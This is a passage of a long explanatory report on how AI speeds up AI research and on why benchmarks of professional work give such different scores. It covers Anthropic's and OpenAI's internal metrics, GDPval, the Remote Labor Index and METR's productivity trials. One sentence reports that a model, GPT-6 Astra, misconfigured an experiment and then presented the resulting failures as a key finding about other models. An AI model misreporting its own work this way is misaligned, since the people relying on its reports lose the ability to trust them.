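Staff gave much higher figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. By October, users of its most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

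Anthropic's official position changed soon afterwards. On 10 November, it declared in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research, based on "what we expect from future models" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it had written that this model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the expected course of the company's research.

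Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so its judgment deserves more weight than Anthropic's word alone, but the public still has to take that judgment on trust.

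### What it means for Claude to "lead" the work

Anthropic also measures how much of its research and development Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the upper levels. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At AL5, it would identify a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution on its own.

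Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026. Globaia gives the monthly shares from March to August as 1%, 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and 26%. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5, so the work that Claude "leads" still has a supervisor. The term describes how people and AI divide a task, not how quickly they finish it or how much it matters. If the work that Claude leads used to fill 26% of researchers' time and now took none, their work overall would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come mostly from the work on which Claude collaborates.

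To produce the ratings, Anthropic had its own models examine Slack messages and other internal documents. It divided the work into 378 kinds of task, according to Globaia. The models' ratings matched those of staff exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time, so Claude rates tasks at least as well as another employee would.

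However, ratings that are accurate to within one level aren't good enough for the headline figure, because a one-level mistake can move a task from "collaborates" to "leads". Suppose Claude wrongly rated a fifth of AL3 tasks as AL4 and a fifth of AL4 tasks as AL3. Because there are far more AL3 tasks, the mistakes wouldn't cancel out, and a true AL4 share of about 13% would appear as 26%. Claude probably didn't make errors that large throughout, since the index showed almost no AL4 work in February. The rise is therefore more convincing than the exact share, provided Anthropic's raters applied the same standard each month. Anthropic also has a developer's usual incentives to report impressive progress, and its own product does the rating.

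The rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code looks much more dramatic, from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic counts lines that it merged into production and could attribute to Claude. Its attribution misses some of Claude's code, and the lines not attributed to Claude include automatically generated material, so the figure probably understates Claude's share. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

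A line counts as Claude's even if an engineer chose the problem, planned the solution and corrected three earlier versions. In the index, the same work might be only at AL3. The code share also covers just one product of research, whereas the index includes tasks such as designing experiments. And an 80% share doesn't mean that Claude has taken over 80% of what engineers used to do, because its lines are mostly additional. If engineers merge 8 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what they merged then.

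### OpenAI's automated research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses this term for an AI that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction and can handle some tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had set the September deadline in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

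OpenAI says it reached the goal "according to our measurements", but it doesn't describe a test with a pass mark. It published statistics on how its researchers use agents, including how often the agents succeed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups.

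The rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents clearly succeeded on 45 tasks out of 100, clearly failed on 15, and the other 40 were uncertain, the published rate would be 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. The estimated task lengths may also be rough. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a study of how people use its Codex agent, calls similar estimates by a model "directional rather than exact".

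Researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded on 70% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help. OpenAI doesn't separate one-line corrections from complete changes of plan. Needing this help is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since interns get directions too. But it would be wrong to assume that someone can leave the agents alone for a few days, especially since OpenAI found that they need more steering on more complex tasks.

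OpenAI also reported that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent solves the problem. eWeek points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing capacity had grown too. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

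The technology writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reading the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. That doesn't fit OpenAI's scores for debugging its research systems, where GPT‑5.6 Sol gained 18 points over GPT‑5.5 in July. But even if results on a fixed set of tasks were flat, success in daily use could rise without any change in the model, because researchers learn which jobs to give an agent and how to explain them.

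### Research without an answer key

Anthropic's most ambitious research test still had a clear score. Agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and were scored on how much of the gap between a known floor and ceiling they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

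Anthropic also tested research judgment on 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Models saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, then chose between the proposal and what the researcher had done. Mythos Preview's proposal won 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments where the researchers made mistakes, so this result doesn't mean the model has better judgment than they do. On 127 other moments where the researcher's choice was already strong, models won only about 20% of the time. If both rates applied to Mythos Preview, it would win more than half of all comparisons only if more than two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were as poor as those in the first set.

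In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and used human judges from outside the AI companies. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This roughly matches Anthropic's own report of large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue, even where it carries out experiments well.

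Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate. An agent whose work the authors would accept 84% of the time could plausibly fail twice in a row. The authors may also have preferred their own approach to a question they had spent months on. To measure how much of the rejection was due to the agents, another human team could work on the same questions, and the authors could judge its work without knowing who had done it.

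## Why do other tests of professional work give much lower scores?

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT‑5.5 beat or tied professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. On the *Remote Labor Index*, which consists of projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, human evaluators found GPT‑5.5's work at least as good as the freelancer's only 6.25% of the time. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a leaderboard from Scale AI, also has scores for two earlier OpenAI models with published GDPval results:

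| Model | GDPval win-or-tie rate | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT‑5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT‑5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

OpenAI had said ChatGPT agent's work was comparable to or better than that of humans in roughly half the cases, but the agent succeeded on 3 of the 240 projects.

Most of this gap must come from the projects or the conditions in which the models attempted them, because the scoring rules are too similar to explain it. In both tests, people compare the model's deliverable with one by a paid professional, and a tie counts as a success.

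Other tests also give low scores. In June, Artificial Analysis reported in *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of tasks. On GDPx, which Kan and colleagues launched in November for the research firm SemiAnalysis, the best score was 12%, and almost every model scored exactly zero in finance and law. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham compared GDPval with two other tests, including APEX‑Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work from the data supplier Mercor.

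Scores on the Remote Labor Index are no longer all low. The industry analyst Dion Hinchcliffe cites a much higher score from Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5.2 in November (*The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026).

| Test and source | Where the tasks come from | Grading | Best score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, Scale Labs and Hinchcliffe | Past projects from the freelance site Upwork | People compare the work with the freelancer's | 2.5% in October 2025, 41.3% in November 2026 | The freelancer's deliverable |
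| AA‑Briefcase, Artificial Analysis | Business projects written by industry experts | Rubric, plus comparisons between models | All criteria met on 3% of tasks, June 2026 | None |
| GDPx, Kan and colleagues | 14 specialist companies | Percentage score for each field and overall | 12.0%, November 2026 | None on the leaderboard |
| Epoch Automation Reports, Hong and colleagues | Regular work at Epoch AI | Rubric based on what Epoch AI expects of staff | 65% of criteria, October 2026 | Epoch AI's standard for staff |
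| APEX‑Agents, Brand and Burnham | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | A model checks facts against a rubric | 30%, February 2026 | Experts did some tasks, to time them |

### Finding the material

A typical GDPval task comes with one reference file, while an AA‑Briefcase task comes with hundreds. The four AA‑Briefcase projects together have nearly 2,000 files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some files contradict one another. An agent has to work out which files matter, and part of what the client wants may appear only in an old message.

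For each rubric criterion, Artificial Analysis identified the smallest set of files a model would have to read to pass. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the criteria that required reading only the request, and about 40% of those that required five or more files. Having to search therefore seems to lower good models' pass rates by around 15 percentage points, although criteria that depend on many files may also be harder in other ways. GPT‑5 also did worse on GDPval when the requests were shortened, which is consistent with this.

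But these models also failed about 45% of the criteria that required no searching, so scattered files only partly explain the low scores.

APEX‑Agents also makes models search for the documents they need. In one task, the agent has to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under EU law. The task's folders contain the relevant documents, along with another client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU. Brand and Burnham think this clutter makes the test more realistic than GDPval, though they can't say how closely it resembles the clutter in a real office.

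### Is it the length of the projects?

Evidence suggests that project length is not why models fail on the Remote Labor Index. Freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project, about four times OpenAI's average estimate for GDPval tasks. But *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that built the test with Scale AI, found that models' success rates were flat or rose slightly on projects that took people longer.

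Across different kinds of work, how long a task takes experts is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. APEX‑Agents tasks took experts only about two hours on average, yet in February the best model scored 30% on them, while the best GDPval score was 74%. Task length may still matter within one kind of work, as it did in GDPval's original results and does in coding.

AA‑Briefcase's "multi-week" projects also test sustained work less than that label suggests, because each of the 91 tasks is a separate run and the agent doesn't carry over its earlier submissions. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 24 minutes per task.

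The type of work probably explains more of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include 3D models, animations, architectural plans and musical arrangements, partly because the test's creators wanted work that evaluators could inspect by eye or ear. Among the failed projects it analyzed, Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% and incomplete deliverables in 35.7%. One project asked for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT‑5.5 submitted an attractive image, but it had used an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was crude and untextured.

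Brand and Burnham also report that the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software, and that programs such as Photoshop wouldn't run on the test's Linux desktop. A freelance designer would have struggled under those conditions too.

A firm that wants help with its accounts should therefore not give much weight to GPT‑5.5's score of 6.25%. The score is good evidence about animation and product design, where GDPval provides little evidence, but weak evidence about spreadsheets.

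### Better than a person, or good enough to use?

A model's deliverable can win a GDPval comparison and still be unusable, because it only has to be better than the human's. The Remote Labor Index adds a minimum standard. Its evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as satisfying the brief at least as well as the freelancer's.

Hong and colleagues judged work against a minimum standard, without a direct comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT‑6 Astra met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work, and on every task Epoch AI would have rejected or revised the output. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge comparing two well-written reports could easily miss such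 a mistake without checking how each experiment was set up.

"Rejected or revised" covers both a report that needs 20 minutes of editing and one that someone has to redo, though, and the 65% average doesn't separate the two. Managers revise most first drafts, including those of good employees.

### Meeting every criterion

A strict rule about partial credit can turn a fairly high score into a very low one. If a task has 20 independent criteria and an agent meets each of them 90% of the time, it meets all 20 with a probability of

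0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

The same agent would score 90% on a test that averages over the criteria. The table shows how often an agent would complete a task perfectly with different numbers of criteria:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | 10 criteria | 20 criteria | 40 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 67% |

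Whether the strict rule is fair depends on the criteria. It treats work as a complete failure for one wrong total, which may make a budget useless, but also for a missing chart title, which takes seconds to fix.

Criteria are rarely independent. An agent that misses an important file will fail every criterion that depends on it, while on an easy task it may pass every criterion. This makes perfect results more common than the formula predicts. If an agent had a 50% chance of passing each of 20 independent criteria, it would complete about one task in a million perfectly. Fable 5 completed 3% of AA‑Briefcase tasks perfectly, though the strongest models passed only roughly half of the criteria, so the criteria it passed must have been concentrated in a few tasks.

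AA‑Briefcase scores would therefore be much higher with partial credit, but they still wouldn't match GDPval's. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model scored above 50% even when Artificial Analysis counted each criterion separately.

Models score higher under the same rule when the work is narrower. GDP.pdf, a test from the data supplier Surge AI, requires models to reason over long professional documents. The best model, Gemini 4 Neon, meets every criterion on 33.4% of tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*. If each task had 20 independent criteria, that score would correspond to meeting each one about 95% of the time.

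### Choosing tasks that models fail

A test maker can also get low scores by leaving out tasks that models do well. If an agent can do 60 of the 100 tasks in a job and the test includes only the other 40, the agent will score zero. That score would be accurate for those 40 tasks but wouldn't measure how much of the whole job the agent can do.

The best model scored only 12% partly because Kan and colleagues wanted finance and cybersecurity tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time. They argue that writing such tasks requires experts, who can make a task hard for the right reasons, and that some popular benchmarks are hard only because their tasks are unfair. They criticise GDPval as "woefully inadequate" for today's models because OpenAI designed it before agents were common. Choosing harder tasks is reasonable, since a test on which every model scores 90% is useless for measuring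 progress.

The scores of zero in finance and law are imprecise because GDPx has only about 19 tasks per field (206 tasks in 11 fields). A model that fails all 19 could still have a true success rate of up to about 15% on similar tasks.

Mercor also selected for difficulty. According to Brand and Burnham, its reviewers used language models to help make the APEX‑Agents tasks harder, and it is unclear how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work. Epoch AI did something similar on a small scale, removing a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Hong and colleagues disclose this and add that Epoch AI now partly automates the chart-making. Keeping the task would have raised the average score and shown more fully how much of Epoch AI's work a model can do.

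GDPval has the opposite problem, because the kinds of work OpenAI excluded probably made the test easier. OpenAI did not, however, choose tasks based on whether models could do them. Neither GDPval nor GDPx is a random sample of anyone's working week.

### What would people score?

Neither the AA‑Briefcase launch results nor the GDPx leaderboard includes a human score, so Fable 5's 3% and Claude Opus 5.5's 12% don't show that these models are below human level. An expert who met each of a task's 20 independent criteria 95% of the time would meet all of them only 36% of the time. A consultant given hundreds of unfamiliar files, one attempt and no colleague to ask would surely miss some requirements too. When METR had maintainers review code that their projects had once accepted, the maintainers rejected nearly a third of it.

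People might still do far better than the models. The experts who wrote the AA‑Briefcase tasks based them on their own professional experience, so presumably someone can do this kind of work. Artificial Analysis could test this by paying a few consultants to attempt a sample of the tasks and grading their work with the same rubric.

The Remote Labor Index does compare models with humans, and the models fall short. A second freelancer who was as good as the first would win or tie at least half the time, so even Fable 5.2's 41.3% is below parity. However, the human deliverables are better than average. Each came from a completed freelance job, and Scale Labs kept only 240 of 550 projects after checking for professional quality, among other things. An ordinary freelancer might well score below 50% against them.

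Scale Labs also reports 94.4% agreement among its evaluators, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because nearly all the early deliverables failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time. A new agreement figure would be much more informative now that models succeed more often.

### Who benefits from a hard test?

OpenAI has an interest in high scores on GDPval, while the makers of these other tests benefit from low scores, which make a new test more newsworthy. In an article for SemiAnalysis's paying subscribers, Kan and colleagues presented the 12% score as proof that GDPx is "a true frontier-level benchmark". The Decoder covered the launch of AA‑Briefcase under the headline *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

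Some of the test makers, including Scale AI, Mercor and Surge, also sell training data to AI developers, and data companies helped to build GDPx too. These companies can benefit commercially when models score badly. If every leading model fails a company's finance tasks, for example, that result helps the company to sell its finance data.

The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, wants policymakers to prepare for automation, and a score that starts near zero and rises steeply supports that message. Artificial Analysis depends on being seen as neutral, but in November it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to launch Google DeepMind's own test of knowledge work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). There is no sign that the partnership helped Google on AA‑Briefcase, where its models did worse at launch than their general ranking would suggest.

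Outside tests need the same checks as OpenAI's, although none of this shows that anyone distorted a score. Some outside tests are harder to check. OpenAI published 220 GDPval tasks with the human deliverables, and Mercor published all 480 APEX‑Agents tasks. All 91 scored AA‑Briefcase tasks are private, with one separate project released as an example, and the Remote Labor Index has 10 public projects. Keeping tasks private protects these tests from contamination, but it also prevents critics from judging whether the tasks are fair.

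### How fast have the scores risen?

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen very quickly:

| Published | Best model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The rate has doubled about every three months, which can't continue for long because two more doublings would take it past 100%. In February, Brand and Burnham expected this test to take longer to saturate than GDPval or APEX‑Agents. The best score has risen about tenfold since then.

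Part of the rise in scores comes from better test conditions. The original budget was $30 per project. By July, the Center for AI Safety was allowing $50 ($150 for Fable 5, because of its higher prices), up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. It had also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the work or the money ran out. The July results cover only new models, so we can't tell how much an older one would have gained from the same help. But Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 with similar tools, and customers can also use critic agents and bigger budgets.

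Human grading matters for the newest figure. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on earlier models. The judge gave GPT‑5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human graders, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, compared with 8.33%, though it ranked the models nearly correctly. The Center says Scale Labs runs the evaluations by hand, but Hinchcliffe takes the 41.3% from Anthropic's own comparisons.

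Progress on AA-Briefcase is harder to measure because the current ranking uses Elo points. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* puts Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September, 158 points above Claude Opus 5, from July. That is a clear improvement, but the gap in points doesn't show whether the share of tasks completed perfectly has risen from 3% to 5% or to 30%. GDPx is too new to show a trend.

Scores on tests that select for difficulty can also rise without any improvement in the model. If a test maker tries a model once on each task and keeps only the tasks it fails, a model with a 50% chance of solving each task will start at 0% and score about 50% on the next attempt. Trying each task several times before selecting it makes this effect much smaller.

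### Do the tests rank models as GDPval does?

They mostly agree on which models are strong, but not on the order. In July, Claude Opus 5 led both GDPval‑AA and AA‑Briefcase, ahead of Fable 5 on each, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. By the end of the year, the results were less uniform:

| Model | GDPval‑AA v2.1 | AA‑Briefcase v1.1 | GDPx | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,866 | 1,796 | 12.0% | 21.3% |
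| Muse Wonder Full | 1,857 | 1,729 | 9.0% | Not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,856 | 1,672 | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Not given | 1,811 | 8.2% | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 1,781 | Not given | 41.3% |
| GPT‑6 Astra | Not in the top 15 | Not in the top 15 | 9.6% | 20.8% |

Opus 5.5 does well on all of these tests, but other models' results vary more. Sonnet 5.5 comes first on AA‑Briefcase but only seventh on GDPx. Fable 5.2 is far ahead of Opus 5.5 on freelance projects but slightly behind it on AA‑Briefcase. Some of these differences are small, and a GDPx score, which is based on 206 tasks, has a margin of error of about 4 points. Safety filters also lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra.

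The gaps between models are more informative than their order. Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 10 points on GDPval‑AA and by 124 on AA‑Briefcase. On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead means winning just over half of comparisons, while a 124-point lead means winning about two-thirds. GDPval's self-contained tasks may no longer separate the best models well, but tasks that involve searching through hundreds of files still do.

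## What do the results say about deployment?

A firm that has an agent do its accounts must pay someone to check the result and redo it if it isn't good enough. Neither cost affects the agent's win-or-tie rate, or OpenAI's claim that GPT‑5.2 worked at more than 11 times the speed of professionals. In an appendix to the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues included the time spent checking and redoing work, and their estimate of the time saved was much smaller.

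### Try the model once, then do it yourself

Suppose a professional gives a task to a model, reviews the deliverable, and does the whole task by hand if it falls short. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the time for the review, *H* is the time the professional needs to do the task, and *w* is the chance that the model's deliverable is good enough.

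For the gold subset, *H* averages 404 minutes and *R* averages 109. GPT‑5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals, so *M* is about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast as without the model. A quicker model would hardly help. If GPT‑5 had finished instantly, the speed-up would have been 1.14.

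A higher win rate helps much more. With the same times and GPT‑5.2's win rate of 70.9%, the professional would be about 1.75 times as fast. But even a model that always won would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast, because each review would still take 109 minutes. Below a win rate of about 28%, trying the model takes more time than it saves. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that GPT‑4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, would have slowed professionals to 0.87 times their normal speed.

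The cost savings are similar. GPT‑5 cost less than 1/400 as much as the professional, but a firm that also paid for the reviews and the repeated work would save only about 15%.

GPT‑5's 39% almost certainly includes ties, judging by OpenAI's later figures. Counting ties is right here, since work as good as a professional's doesn't need to be redone. If only clear wins counted, the speed-up would be 1.08 for GPT‑5 and 1.28 for GPT‑5.2.

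### Changing the assumptions

Several of the formula's other assumptions are doubtful, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction. The table shows the effect of changing them one at a time. Unless noted otherwise, both columns use GPT‑5's 4.5 minutes.

| Assumption | Speed-up at *w* = 39.0% | Speed-up at *w* = 70.9% |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 1.12 | 1.75 |
| The model takes 37 minutes | 1.03 | 1.53 |
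| A review takes 30 minutes | 1.44 | 2.66 |
| Repairing a rejected deliverable takes half as long as doing the task | 1.71 | 2.34 |
| Someone also reviews the professional's work | 1.20 | 1.95 |
| The professional needs half the estimated time | 0.85 | 1.17 |

The 37 minutes come from OpenAI's claim that GPT‑5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as a professional. If that is true and a professional needs 404 minutes, GPT‑5.2 took at most about 37, which could be eight times as long as GPT‑5 took. The best single estimate for GPT‑5.2 is therefore between 1.5 and 1.75.

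The review time is probably longer than many offices would need, because it comes from GDPval's graders, who had to read an unfamiliar request and compare at least two deliverables. A manager who wrote the request and has only one deliverable to check could be much quicker. But the professionals estimated their own working times, and if their estimates were twice the true times, GPT‑5 would have slowed them down.

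The formula's assumption that nothing can be salvaged probably counts against the model more than its other assumptions. It means that a professional who finds one wrong total in a spreadsheet throws the spreadsheet away and starts again. In METR's small study of coding patches, repairs took about a third as long as the original work.

Patwardhan and colleagues also multiply an average win rate by an average working time, which is accurate only if the model does equally well on short and long tasks. They found that it does worse on long ones. Suppose half the tasks take 2 hours and half take about 11.5, which keeps the average at 404 minutes, and the model wins 49% of the short tasks and 29% of the long ones. Its average win rate is still 39%, but the speed-up falls from 1.12 to 1.04 because the model fails more often on the tasks that take longest to redo.

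A manager who knows what the model is good at can do better than the formula suggests. If the model wins 70% of comparisons on half the tasks and 8% on the rest, and all tasks take equally long, using it only on the first half gives a speed-up of 1.27. That knowledge takes time to acquire, and a single score for 44 occupations doesn't provide it.

### How bad are the bad deliverables?

The formula treats every loss as unusable, but only about 29% of the experts' ratings of GPT‑5's losses were bad or catastrophic. If a firm redid only the work with those ratings, it would redo about 18% of all tasks instead of 61%, and the speed-up from GPT‑5 would be about 2.2.

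That standard is generous. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output in its tests of much newer models, and the bankers who reviewed GPT‑5.4's work wouldn't have sent any of it to a client. The time saved depends at least as much on the quality required as on the model used.

Even rare catastrophic mistakes would recur in regular use. Of GPT‑5's losses, 3% were catastrophic, which amounts to roughly one task in 55. GPT‑5.2 lost 29.1% of its comparisons, so if the same share of its losses were catastrophic, the rate would be about one task in 115. At that rate, a team that gave the model 20 tasks a week would get a catastrophic deliverable about every six weeks.

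Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't include the cost of such mistakes. At GDPval's wages, a model with GPT‑5.2's win rate would save about $170 per task. If nobody caught the catastrophic deliverables, they would cancel out that saving once they cost more than about $19,000 each on average. If the reviewer caught nine out of ten, the break-even cost would be about $190,000. Rudeness to a customer costs far less than that, but a wrong diagnosis or fraudulent advice could cost far more.

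The figure of one in 115 is very uncertain. GPT‑5.2's losses may have been milder than GPT‑5's, or the obvious faults may have disappeared while the hidden ones remained. The experts also rated only the losses, so they would have missed a dangerous error in a deliverable that won. They didn't rate the human deliverables this way, although professionals also make catastrophic mistakes. A firm needs to know the difference between the model's rate of catastrophic mistakes and the professionals' rate, which nobody has measured on these tasks.

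### Slower with AI, but convinced of the opposite

Researchers can also directly measure whether AI saves time. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they regularly contributed to, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

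The programmers had to define each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't appear more productive by splitting one job into several. The researchers also counted the time spent revising code after another developer had reviewed it, which a benchmark that grades only the first version would not measure.

The trial was a hard test for AI. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code and very high standards. Becker and colleagues don't claim the result applies to other work or later models. The 95% interval for the slowdown also runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could have been slight. The programmers' belief that they were faster is the more worrying result, because many firms judge their AI tools by asking the people who use them.

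METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial, and by 4% for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

By then, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. If the programmers had held back a fifth of their tasks, and AI would have halved the time on those, a measured saving of 4% would correspond to a true saving of about 13%.

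METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and considers them only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up is. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part for reasons unrelated to AI. Some participants ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken.

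### What workers say they gain

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Gains in speed and value differ because people take on different work when some of it becomes easy. Suppose an analyst used to write one report a day. With AI, she finishes the report by lunch and spends the afternoon building a dashboard that would have taken two days by hand. She has done three days' work in one, but if the dashboard is worth a fifth as much as the report, she has produced 1.2 times the value of her usual day.

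GDPval has the same limitation. A model might take ten minutes to make a dashboard that would take a person two days, but it saves two days only if someone would otherwise have spent that time making it.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold gain or more. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so the respondents may be unusually keen on AI or unusually annoyed by it.

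OpenAI's customers gave a much lower estimate at the end of 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT‑5.2, it reported that the average user of its business product said AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day, which means getting through 8 to 13% more work in an eight-hour day. Heavy users reported saving more than 10 hours a week. These are also self-reports, and they cover the whole working day, including meetings and other work done without AI.

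### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of these pull requests from 802 developers, along with records of each developer's AI use.

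By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Some of that increase could have causes other than AI, such as company-wide changes. The study therefore compared each developer's output with their own earlier output, and with that of colleagues in the same month whose AI use hadn't changed. Its main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive, measured by pull requests.

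Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. They may have learned to use it well, but productive developers also tend to use the tools more, and the models improved during the same months. Other statistical methods give smaller effects, some of which could be due to chance.

A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the number, but He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, whereas splitting up work would have made it smaller, and the share of routine maintenance didn't rise. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, which could be good or bad because the researchers can't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

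The gain also depended on the age of the project. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This fits METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers were slower with AI on large, mature projects. Benchmarks made of self-contained tasks are probably more like the newer projects. The company is also a favourable case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

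### Who reviewed all that code?

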